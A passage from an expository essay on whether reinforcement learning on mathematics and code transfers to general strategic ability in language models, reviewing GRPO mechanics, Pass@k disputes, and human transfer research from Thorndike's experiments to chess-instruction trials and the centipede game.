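# Does training on mathematics and code produce general strategic agency?

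## What is being asked, and how transfer is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, first learn by predicting text and then go through further training. Developers now devote much of that later training to mathematics and programming, largely because a computer can check whether an answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. If a developer rewards a model only for correct proofs and passing programs, should we expect the model to also get better at negotiating, running a business or planning a campaign?

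When practice at one task changes performance at another, psychologists call it transfer, and they have argued for more than a century about how far it reaches in people. In language models, two things might transfer. Training could make a model better at planning and anticipating what others will do in fields it never practised. It could also make the model more inclined to do these things, so that it might pursue a goal over many steps where it would previously have answered a question and stopped. Someone might welcome the ability but worry about the inclination, and a test that detects one may miss the other.

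### How the training works

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for training language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a second model trained on people's preferences to score each answer. RLVR replaces that model with a function that checks the answer.

In each round of training, the model receives a problem and writes several separate attempts at it. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training rule then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that attempts with rewards above the average for that problem become more probable and those below it less probable. The process repeats with the updated model and another problem.

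The size of the adjustment depends on each attempt's *advantage*. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used rule that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the formula is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation for right-or-wrong marks is √(2 × 6)/8 ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two correct attempts each get a strong push upwards, the six wrong ones each get a weaker push downwards, and the pushes sum to zero.

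If all eight attempts had been wrong, or all eight correct, there would have been nothing to compare and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens. The chance that a group is unanimous, meaning all its attempts are correct or all are wrong, is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the model's success rate on the problem and G is the number of attempts. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight are unanimous. Across about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, the share was 44%. In this form of RLVR, the model learns from problems that it can already solve some of the time.

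Every word of an attempt shares the same advantage, regardless of which step earned the mark, so anything that tends to accompany correct answers becomes more frequent, including general habits of working. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained a base model (the model as it stood before this training) with 16 attempts per question, and rewarded only correct final results and a required layout. The share of problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, that the model solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and without being shown how, it began to stop partway, reconsider a step and try another route. If anything from this training helps in a negotiation, it is more likely to be these habits than the algebra.

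In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to predict finished solutions word by word, without attempting the problems itself. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by SFT to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while the other learned only from whether its own answers were right.

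### One attempt or many

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to do something new, or that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by varying the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves on one attempt, and Pass@N is the share it solves at least once in N attempts. For a single problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which grows quickly with N. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that a model solves once in a hundred tries. With 256 tries, the chance of at least one success is 92%. If training lowers the success rate to one in ten thousand, that chance falls to 2.5%.

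Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions at different numbers of attempts per problem. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt (Pass@1), but the base models scored higher with tens or hundreds, leading by about nine percentage points on one benchmark at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't expand the range of problems it can solve.

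That conclusion now looks too general. Yang retested nine publicly released models under ordinary limits on response length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result was marginal and did not survive correction for the number of comparisons. Base models' long-winded responses were part of the problem. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its responses, against 12.2% for a trained version, and the checker marks unfinished responses as wrong. With a much higher limit and 1,060 competition problems absent from the training data, two small models showed real crossovers and two larger ones showed no loss, so the effect occurs after RLVR in some models but not all.

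The dispute matters less for transfer to practical tasks than it might seem. A company negotiating with a supplier usually gets one attempt. If training raises a model's rate of sound offers from one in ten to nine in ten, the model is a better negotiator for most purposes, even if it has learned no new moves. Pass@N is more relevant to whether training could produce strategies that the base model would never produce.

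### What strategic agency consists of

Negotiating or running a campaign draws on planning, strategic reasoning, persistence, and a disposition to use them. A model can have any of these without the others, and each needs its own kind of test.

Planning means choosing a sequence of steps towards a goal while considering what each step makes possible or rules out. The puzzle game Sokoban tests this fairly directly. The player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so a box in the wrong corner stays there and the game is lost, even if many moves remain. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses Sokoban as one of four environments for training and testing agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sends a model across a grid with obstacles and compares its choices with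 the best possible ones. Written tests, such as ACPBench, pose planning problems in language. They are easy to run, but a model that answers questions about plans correctly may still fail when it has to carry one out.

Strategic reasoning involves other agents, whose choices affect which choice is best. In a standard laboratory game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be near 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others work that out and choose 33, the best choice is about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads towards zero. Because the best number depends on the other players, the game measures how well a player models them. A mathematics problem doesn't test this, since it doesn't change in response to the solver.

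Persistence is harder to isolate. The obvious test is to give the model a long task with setbacks and record whether it tries another approach, gives up, or declares success too early. But a model can also fail a long task because of small errors. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. A tester could mistake this inaccuracy for a lack of persistence, so a fair test also has to measure accuracy on single steps.

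Disposition is what an agent tends to do when it could do otherwise. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure it. The researchers first test a model on subtasks to establish what it can do, then give it a larger task that combines them and check whether it performs as well as its capabilities would allow. Most of the models they tested fell short, especially at gathering information, which they did too little of on the larger task even though they were capable of it. This method measures disposition towards an assigned goal. Finding out whether a model pursues goals that nobody assigned requires different tests, in which doing nothing strategic is a good option.

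### Near and far

*Near transfer* is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained one, and *far transfer* is improvement on tasks that share little obvious content or setting with it. These definitions are vague about what counts as far. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed that vagueness for a century of inconclusive debate and proposed nine dimensions along which a transfer can be near or far.

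Three of their dimensions concern content. The first is the kind of skill, which can range from a fixed procedure to a general principle. The second is the change that researchers look for, such as greater speed, greater accuracy or a different approach. The third is the demand on memory, which depends on whether the learner is told which skill to apply or has to recall it and recognise that it fits. Transfer from mathematics to negotiation is demanding on all three. The procedure for solving a quadratic equation is useless to a negotiator, but a principle such as working backwards from the desired outcome might help. The benefit would appear as a different approach, and nothing in the situation would prompt the model to use the principle.

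The other six dimensions concern context. The distances below are rough judgements for a model that negotiates a contract after training on mathematics.

| Context | In training | In the negotiation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Algebra, geometry, number theory | Prices, law, the other side's interests | Far |
| Function | An exercise with a known answer | A deal with consequences | Far |
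| Social setting | The model works alone | Another party responds and may bluff | Far |
| Modality | Written text | Written text, perhaps speech | Near |
| Time | During training | Weeks or months later | Little effect, since stored parameters don't fade |
| Physical setting | A data centre | A data centre | None |

Transfer from mathematics to negotiation is therefore far in most of the ways that matter for strategy, though a text-based model avoids some obstacles a student would face. Transfer from mathematics to programming would be much nearer. Barnett and Ceci concluded from their framework that a single effect size for far transfer is "misguided". They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but other important conditions had not been tested.

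Research on language models has a similar problem with the word "generalisation". Liu and colleagues separate in-domain tests, such as training an agent to shop on Amazon and testing it on eBay, from cross-domain tests, where the tools, situations or goals differ substantially. They note that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from in-domain tests. A model said to "generalise to unseen tasks" may therefore only have done well on new problems of the kind it was trained on.

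### Measuring an effect

Studies of people usually report an *effect size*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different tests. They write the effect size as d, or as g when they have corrected it for small samples. If trained pupils average 105 on a test, untrained pupils average 100 and the standard deviation is 15, then d is 5/15, or 0.33. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained pupil outscores about 63% of the untrained group.

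The meaning of an effect size depends on the comparison group. Pupils in a new and exciting programme may do better than pupils who carried on as usual because they expect to improve, or because adults are paying attention to them. An *active control group* spends the same number of hours on another engaging activity, so that expectation and attention are roughly equal in both groups.

Experiments on models need an active control, even though models have no hopes about the outcome. Almost any further training can teach a base model to finish its answers and put them in the expected format, and either will raise its scores on unrelated tests. It is therefore better to compare the trained model with a copy that received as much training on something else. *DeepSeekMath* reports an experiment of this type, using text prediction without reinforcement. One small model was trained on 400 billion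 tokens of code and another on the same amount of general text, and then both received the same mathematics training. On a set of school word problems, the model trained on code scored 21.9% and the other scored 19.1%. The 2.8-point gap is a fairer estimate of what code contributes to mathematics than the full rise from 2.9%, where both models would have started.

Ratios can also mislead. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics. One of their SFT models scored +741.5 on this index for other reasoning tasks, even though it got worse on two of the four tests in that group. Nearly all of the figure came from ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7% and the trained model 69.3%, and dividing by a small gain in mathematics inflated it further. The base model's score was low enough that some of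 the improvement may have come from learning to answer in a usable form.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues more broadly that reported gains in reasoning should be considered provisional until researchers control for side effects of the training, such as models declining to answer less often. A model that stops declining questions will gain some marks by guessing. Testing one trained model on a thousand questions gives a precise score for that model but doesn't show whether a second training run would produce a similar result, so Liu and colleagues did each training run three times.

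The weakest evidence for transfer is a correlation between expertise and general ability. Suppose that strong chess players score above average on intelligence tests. Chess may have made them more intelligent, but intelligent people may also win more often and keep playing, or good schooling may have improved both their chess and their test scores. To show transfer, a researcher has to assign people to the training, preferably at random, and measure them before and after. Similarly, if the models best at mathematics are also the best negotiators, they may simply be larger or have had more training of every kind. The informative comparison is between the same model before and after its mathematics training.

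### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that skills consist of specific elements, so training helps with a new task only to the extent that the task reuses them. The psychologist Edward Thorndike argued roughly this from 1901 onwards. The other expectation is that solving hard problems trains a general ability that helps in any field. *Rethinking transfer*, an essay on the history of the idea, calls this ability a kind of "mental muscle".

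AI researchers disagree about which to expect of language models, and supporters of either view can point to the model that DeepSeek trained. It developed a tendency to reconsider its own steps without being shown examples of this, and the tendency is not specific to mathematics. But the model remained limited at writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow focus of its training.

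## School subjects: do Latin, geometry and arithmetic train the mind?

Educators call the "mental muscle" view *formal discipline*. Its defenders held that hard school subjects strengthen faculties such as reasoning, attention and memory. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) traces the idea to Plato, who thought that training in arithmetic made even dull people quicker. It also quotes John Locke, who wanted people to learn mathematics "not so much to make them mathematicians as to make them reasonable creatures".

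By the end of the nineteenth century, books for teachers described in some detail how school subjects were supposed to train the mind. Joseph Payne credited arithmetic with forming habits of attention and orderly argument, and C. L. Morgan valued Latin for training perception and generalisation. R. Wormell wrote that people drilled in mathematics are better at choosing the easiest or most direct of several ways to reach a goal. His claim about planning is close to what some people now expect of language models.

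If the doctrine is right, practice with one kind of material should improve performance with another. William James tested this on himself in 1890 and found that learning *Paradise Lost* by heart did not help him memorise French poetry.

### Judging areas and marking words

Thorndike and his fellow psychologist Robert Woodworth ran a more careful series of experiments. In the first experiment that *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901) describes in detail, six people guessed the areas of about 125 paper shapes, with three squares of known size for comparison. The six then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, making one to two thousand guesses and checking the true area after each. Finally, they judged the original shapes again.

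By the end of practice, their guesses were off by about 2 square centimetres on average. They then went back to the test rectangles, which were almost the same shape as the practice ones but came without the answers. Their average error on these halved, from about 14 to 7. On triangles, circles and irregular figures of the same sizes, it fell only from about 18 to 14, and two of the six people got worse. The person who improved most on the unfamiliar figures had noticed a constant bias in the practice guesses and formed a habit of correcting for it.

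In a later paper of the series, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise scanning printed pages for one kind of word. One person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut their time by 30% and their errors from 22 to 11. When they marked other parts of speech, their time fell by only about 3% and their errors rose from 15 to 50. Five others practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy improved most on new letter pairs that included *e* or *s*, on pages with the same layout. Some of their gains in speed came from repeating the test rather than from transfer, since eight people with no training also took 5 to 14% less time on their second attempt.

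These experiments were small, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them "rough". The area experiment had no untrained group, and the pages in the marking tests varied in difficulty. A defender of Latin could also object that crossing out verbs is not the kind of hard thinking the doctrine is about. Still, the experiments undermined the assumption that "attention" or "observation" is a single ability. If it were, practice at marking verbs should have helped people mark adverbs.

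### Identical elements

These experiments led Thorndike to the view that training helps only where tasks overlap. He and Woodworth called the shared parts *identical elements*. On this theory, practising addition improves multiplication only to the extent that multiplying involves adding, and learning French helps with German partly because both involve looking words up in a dictionary.

Thorndike's theory allows for fairly broad transfer. He counted ideas about aims, methods and general principles among the most important identical elements, so a habit of checking one's work could carry over from algebra to accounting. This breadth also makes the theory hard to refute. He defined identical elements as mental processes with the same "cell action in the brain", which nobody could observe, so a researcher who found an unexpected transfer could always suppose that the tasks shared some element.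 The theory's more testable implication is that the benefit should shrink as tasks become less alike.

Much of the research over the next 25 years fits that pattern. In 1911 W. G. Sleight reported an experiment in which schoolgirls spent 12 hours over six weeks memorising poetry, tables or the gist of prose passages. On average across ten memory tests, the trained groups finished 5 to 10 points ahead of an untrained group. Repeating the tests alone raised scores by about 52 points. In 1916 Nellie Hewins found that practice observing plants improved pupils' scores by 34% on biological observation tests and by 5% on other observation tests.

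The results for geometry were somewhat better. Harold Rugg, also in 1916, compared 326 engineering students taking a 15-week course in descriptive geometry with 78 students who weren't taking it. The engineering students' advantage was 48.5 points on a test with geometrical objects, 19.4 on a test of picturing letters, and 15.8 and −1.1 on two arithmetic tests. A third of the engineering students showed no transfer.

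The tests used to argue for Latin were weak. In 1914, pupils whose Latin lessons stressed the origins of English words averaged 61% on English vocabulary and spelling, compared with 32% for pupils taking a modern language. But the test words included "benevolence" and "legible", which come from Latin, and nobody had measured how much either group improved.

### Thorndike's comparison of high-school pupils

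In 1924 Thorndike published a study that bears on whether a year of mathematics or Latin makes pupils more intelligent. It compared about 8,500 American high-school pupils who took an intelligence test before and after a year of school. The theory of formal discipline predicts that pupils who took the demanding subjects would gain more than the rest. Attridge and Inglis summarise the result as small gains for French, chemistry and trigonometry, and gains barely above zero for arithmetic, geometry and algebra.

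A second study added 5,000 pupils. When the results of the two studies were averaged, algebra, geometry and trigonometry as a group ranked first, with an advantage of 3.0 points. Civics and economics followed at 2.9, and chemistry and physics at 2.7. Latin and French were at 0.8, the same as physical training, and drama was last at −0.5. This ranking is unreliable, because the figure for civics and economics rose from 0.3 in the first study to 5.5 in the second, a larger difference than the 3.5 points between mathematics and drama.

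A pupil's initial score predicted the year's gain much better than the choice of subjects did. Thorndike suggested that schools had mistaken selection for training, because the subjects that seemed to produce good thinkers were the ones the ablest pupils took, first Greek and Latin and later physics and trigonometry. He predicted that physical education and drama would gain the same reputation if the ablest pupils took them.

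The study's main weakness is that pupils chose their subjects. Thorndike allowed for their initial ability, but not for other reasons for taking trigonometry, such as ambition or an interest in puzzles. These would probably have made mathematics look more effective than it was, so the small differences are still evidence against formal discipline. Because every pupil was at school, the study also could not detect a benefit that all subjects provided equally. Later research did find that extra schooling raises intelligence scores.

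### Judd's underwater target

The psychologist Charles Judd thought that the teacher's method mattered more than the subject. In an experiment he reported in 1908, two groups of boys threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target is not where it appears to be. One group had heard a full explanation of this effect, refraction, while the other had to learn by trial and error. At first the two groups did about equally well. When Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

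Judd's experiment became one of the most widely quoted on transfer, even though he did not report how many boys took part, what he told them or any of their scores. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment in 1941 with 90 boys of about 14. They switched from darts to an air gun because the darts tended to bounce off the water. With the target six inches under water, boys who had no explanation needed an average of 9.1 shots to master it. Those who had read a short explanation needed 8.5, and those whose explanation included a sentence about the effect of depth needed 7.7. At two inches, the averages were 6.0, 5.4 and 4.6.

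Hendrickson and Schroeder took their results as confirmation that theory helps transfer, but the results support Judd only in part. All three groups improved by about 3.1 shots between the first depth and the second, so the untaught boys gained as much from their earlier practice as the others. The boys who were taught the theory did better at both depths, whereas Judd had seen no benefit until the depth changed. Only the largest gap between groups, 1.4 shots at the second depth (about 0.6 standard deviations), would pass a conventional significance test.

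Judd's idea can also be reconciled with Thorndike's, because a principle that applies at both depths can itself be an identical element, and Thorndike's own list included general principles. They differed more over what to expect from ordinary lessons. Judd expected a well-taught principle to transfer much further than drill, but he too rejected the claim that mathematics or Latin trains a general power of reasoning. His experiment tested only near transfer, since the target moved up by a few inches, and understanding refraction gives a boy no obvious advantage in an argument.

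### Advanced mathematics and the word "if"

Reasoning from a rule to its consequences is a fairer test of formal discipline, since defenders of mathematics have usually claimed that it teaches logic. Many studies of such reasoning compare people at different stages of mathematical training. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020), for example, compares groups from students to professors. Differences between such groups may arise because more logical people stay in mathematics.

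Attridge and Inglis instead followed pupils for a year in England, where pupils can drop mathematics at 16. At the start and end of the year, they tested 44 who continued with mathematics and 38 who took English literature without mathematics. The test had 32 abstract questions about rules such as "if there is a T on the card, then there is a 7", and pupils had to say whether a conclusion followed. The last column shows how the mathematics pupils' willingness to accept each inference changed, in standard deviations.

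| Inference | Example | Valid in formal logic? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | There is a T, so there is a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
| Denial of the antecedent | There is no T, so there is no 7 | No | −0.61 |
| Affirmation of the consequent | There is a 7, so there is a T | No | −0.47 |
| Modus tollens | There is no 7, so there is no T | Yes | −0.45 |

The literature pupils did not change significantly on any of the four inferences. The mathematics pupils moved towards formal logic on the first three and away from it on modus tollens, which they became less willing to accept although it is valid. Attridge and Inglis think these pupils had come to treat an "if" rule as relevant only when its first part is true, and so to disregard it when there is no T or when they haven't been told whether there is one.

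Their explanation is that school mathematics mostly uses modus ponens. To solve an equation, a pupil assumes that it holds and repeatedly works out what follows. Proof by contradiction, which uses modus tollens, comes later. The pupils also had no lessons in the logic of "if", and only one of the 929 examination questions set for the course over three years contained an explicit "if … then" sentence.

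A year of mathematics did change how pupils reasoned on problems they had not been taught, which is more than Thorndike's results would suggest. But the change was narrow. Both groups improved slightly on a test of spotting patterns in shapes, a common measure of intelligence, and on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. The mathematics pupils did not improve reliably more on either test, and these improvements did not account for the change in their logical reasoning. The reasoning problems, which used letters and numbers on cards, were also fairly close to algebra.

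The study was not randomised, and the mathematics pupils started well ahead on the pattern test, scoring 9.6 out of 18 against 6.9. The result held after adjustment for this difference, but Attridge and Inglis caution that the benefit may be limited to pupils who choose the subject.

Getting worse at modus tollens could harm strategic reasoning. Suppose a shopkeeper is sure that a rival with spare stock would cut its prices. If the prices stay up, the shopkeeper needs modus tollens to conclude that the rival has no spare stock. The study didn't test problems like this, and people often reason better about familiar situations than about cards. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that practice at deduction improves every kind of deduction a planner needs.

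### Market sums and school sums in India

The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and their colleagues tested transfer within arithmetic in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. Their field staff posed as shoppers and bought unusual quantities from children working in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. A shopper might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the total was 16 + 21 = 37 rupees and give 163 rupees in change. According to the Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the experiments included more than 1,400 child sellers, most aged 14 or 15, and the unusual quantities kept them from relying on memorised prices.

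According to MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills* (2025), the 201 sellers in the first study, in Kolkata, got such sums right 95 to 98% of the time by the second try. When the researchers then gave them a standard national school test, only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54% could do two subtractions with two-digit numbers. A second study, of 400 sellers in Delhi, had much the same result, although many of these children were still at school.

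The researchers also ran the test in reverse, with 200 pupils from 17 Delhi schools who did not work in markets. With pencil, paper, unlimited time and one chance to correct themselves, 96% solved typical school problems. In a pretend market the figure fell to 60%, even though they still had paper and as much time as they wanted. A third study, of more than 200 children in Delhi, gave the same problems to both groups:

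| Problem | Children who work in markets | Schoolchildren who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Market transaction, limited time, no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Division and subtraction, with pencil and paper | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a boy buying two vegetables, no aids | About a third | Under 1% |

The sellers failed on school problems and the schoolchildren failed on market problems, which rules out some simple explanations. If only the sellers had failed, the cause could have been poor schooling or unfamiliarity with written tests, and a good school might still build a general skill. If only the schoolchildren had failed, market sums might simply be harder. Because the children were not randomly assigned to markets or classrooms, a gap in one direction could also have meant that one group was abler to begin with. But neither group did better on both kinds of problem, as a group with a better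 general command of arithmetic should have.

The two settings were also close by Barnett and Ceci's standards. Both kinds of problem need multiplication, addition and subtraction. The purpose of the calculation, the people present and the tools were different, and these differences were enough to produce large failures. Some skill did carry over, since 60% of the schoolchildren managed in the pretend market, but a child's score on school problems was a poor predictor of how they would do there.

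The sellers and the schoolchildren seem to have learned different procedures. To multiply 490 by 20, a seller might work out 500 × 20 and subtract 200, as The Hechinger Report describes, while schoolchildren tend to write out the long multiplication. Banerjee told MIT News that the schoolchildren "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it", and Judd also thought that transfer depends on understanding. But the sellers' quick methods weren't enough for them to pass the school test, and Duflo warns against replacing abstract problems with concrete ones. Banerjee suspects that schools present each sum as having only one correct method, and that teaching children to estimate the answer first would help. When the study came out, the team was still considering how to test this idea.

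## Chess lessons, and chess players in other strategic games

Chess is a better test than any school subject of whether practising strategy in one field makes people better strategists in others. Unlike a child doing sums, a chess player has an opponent, and has to plan several moves ahead and allow for the other side's replies. Benjamin Franklin was sure that skills learned in chess carry over to other parts of life. He wrote in 1786 that chess players may learn foresight, circumspection and caution, since "life is a kind of chess".

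*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players in general cognitive ability, and that stronger players tend to outscore weaker ones. To find out whether chess causes these differences, researchers have taught it to children and compared their later results with those of other children. Economists have also tested expert chess players in strategic games unlike chess.

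### Lessons for children

The case for chess lessons rests largely on *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016). This meta-analysis combined 24 studies covering 2,788 young people who had chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. The chess group was ahead by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. Longer courses had larger effects, and Sala and Gobet estimated that a meaningful benefit requires at least about 25 to 30 hours of lessons.

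Almost all of these studies compared chess pupils with pupils who carried on as usual. Only one had an active control group, and it found an advantage for chess of 0.10 standard deviations. One study can't settle the matter, so Sala and Gobet also looked at music lessons, where many more studies had active controls. Children who took music lessons were 0.25 standard deviations ahead of children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 ahead of children who did another activity. Working-memory training showed a similar drop. If chess resembles music in this respect, most of the 0.34 comes from novelty and enthusiasm. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on an analogy.

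Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, compared 233 Italian primary-school pupils who had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of draughts (checkers) or only their ordinary lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, after adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess pupils averaged 1.64, the draughts pupils 1.75 and the others 1.83. Differences this small could easily arise by chance. In a second experiment with 52 pupils, 15 hours of chess or the board game Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the ordinary-lessons class 2.60.

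Neither experiment is strong. The first did not assign classes at random. The second did, but with only one class per activity, so any difference could reflect the class or its teacher. A six-question test on which the average pupil gets about two right is also a coarse measure. The experiments make a large benefit from chess unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

*Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2018) reports a far larger trial in England. The trial involved 100 schools and 4,009 pupils, according to *Chess in Primary Schools*, a summary from its funder, the Education Endowment Foundation. In the schools that offered chess, pupils aged nine and ten had up to 30 hours of lessons from experienced players during the 2013/14 school year, usually in place of a subject such as music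 or physical education. In the national examinations of summer 2015, a year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils did no better than the others in mathematics, literacy or science.

Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, doubted that this result is strong evidence. Foley was affiliated with the charity that had provided the lessons. They pointed out that nobody tested the pupils when the lessons ended, so an early benefit could have faded. They also argued that the examination was too easy to show an improvement, since the average mark in mathematics was 70% and about half the pupils scored above 75%.

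The first objection is fair, though Franklin did not have in mind a benefit that vanishes within a year. The second is weaker because, although an easy examination would hide gains among the best pupils, the other half had plenty of room to improve. A more serious limitation is that close to half the children in both groups already played chess before the trial, which reduced the contrast between the groups. On the other hand, the comparison schools had no substitute activity, so enthusiasm alone could have put the chess pupils ahead, yet they did no better.

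### Marks and risk-taking in Bangladesh

Rural Bangladesh is a better place to look for an effect because few children there know chess. In *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes*, Islam, Lee and Nicholas (2019) randomly chose eight of 16 rural primary schools to receive a chess course for ten-year-olds. Two qualified coaches gave 24 hours of lessons over three weeks, and the children practised against each other for another six hours.

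A mathematics test straight after the course showed no clear benefit. In the national examination nine to ten months later, the chess pupils were 0.71 grade points ahead in mathematics on a five-point scale. This difference is significant by the usual standard (p = 0.03), but Islam and colleagues measured more than 20 outcomes, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the false-discovery rate for the mathematics result was 16%, which means that about one in six results at least this strong would be expected to be false alarms. The chess pupils did not do reliably better in other subjects, or on tests of creativity and attention.

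The result for risk-taking was more robust. Each child chose one of six gambles, numbered from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest), and a coin toss decided the prize. In the later round, the safest gamble paid five tokens whatever happened, while the riskiest paid 15 tokens for heads and nothing for tails. Children in the comparison schools averaged 2.65 on this scale, and children in the chess schools averaged about 1.75 higher. The corrected false-discovery rate was about 3%.

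The task doesn't show whether these children had gained an ability or changed in disposition. The riskiest gamble paid 7.5 tokens on average, so a child who had become better at weighing up odds would choose it more often, but so would a child who had come to enjoy taking risks. Islam and colleagues lean towards a change in habits, because the difference was small and uncertain just after the lessons and large nine months later. By then 94% of the chess pupils had played a classmate in the past week, so they had spent months competing as well as a few weeks learning. If the game had taught them to think further ahead, they might also have become more patient, but they were no more willing than other children to wait for a larger reward.

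### The centipede game

None of these trials put children into an unfamiliar game of strategy. Economists have done this with expert adults, and the game they have argued about most is the centipede game. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass. The total prize doubles with each pass, but whoever stops takes the larger share. These are the payoffs in the usual six-move version:

| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
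|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Second player stops at move 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First player stops at move 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Second player stops at move 4 | $8 | $32 |
| First player stops at move 5 | $64 | $16 |
| Second player stops at move 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 |

*Backward induction* means working out the last move first and reasoning back from there. At move 6, the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so they stop. The first player can foresee this at move 5, where the choice is therefore between $64 now and $32 a move later, so they stop too. The same reasoning applies at moves 4, 3 and 2. At move 1, the choice is between $4 and $2, so the first player should stop immediately. The two players then get $5 in total, although they would have got $320 if both had passed at every move.

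Hardly anyone plays like this. In early experiments with students at Caltech and a nearby college, only one of 138 took the money at every opportunity. Chess players seemed likely to be an exception because they routinely imagine a future position and work back to the present move.

In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game at tournaments in Spain, and 69% of first movers stopped at once. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) repeated the experiment at two American tournaments, following the original design as closely as they could, and only 3.9% of first movers stopped at once. The breakdown for the Spanish players comes from Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page that reproduces the data.

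| First movers who stopped at once | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (the highest title) | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| International Masters | 22 of 29 | 0 of 12 |
| Other masters | 11 of 15 | 2 of 32 |
| All players | 69% of 211 | 3.9% of 102 |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance, and chess skill cannot explain it either, since both samples included Grandmasters. Palacios-Huerta and Volij attributed their result to skill combined with confidence in the opponent's skill, and wrote that backward induction is "second nature to expert chess players". Levitt and colleagues replied that the centipede game is a poor test, because even players who understand backward induction perfectly can have good reasons to pass.

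One such reason is concern for the other player. Passing at move 6 costs the second player $64 and gives the first player an extra $224, so anyone who values a stranger's dollar at 29 cents or more should pass. In the American experiment, seven of the 19 players who reached move 6 passed. They could not have been hoping for something in return, because the game ended with that move.

The other reason is what a player believes about the opponent. Suppose the first player is entirely selfish. Stopping at move 1 pays $4. Passing pays $2 if the opponent stops at move 2, and at least $16 if the opponent passes. Passing therefore pays more on average whenever the opponent's chance of passing is above one in seven. In the American sample, about 90% of second players passed, and first players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average. A few generous players are enough to make passing worthwhile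 for selfish ones. If seven in 19 opponents will pass at move 6, a selfish player at move 5 can expect about $115 from passing, compared with $64 from stopping.

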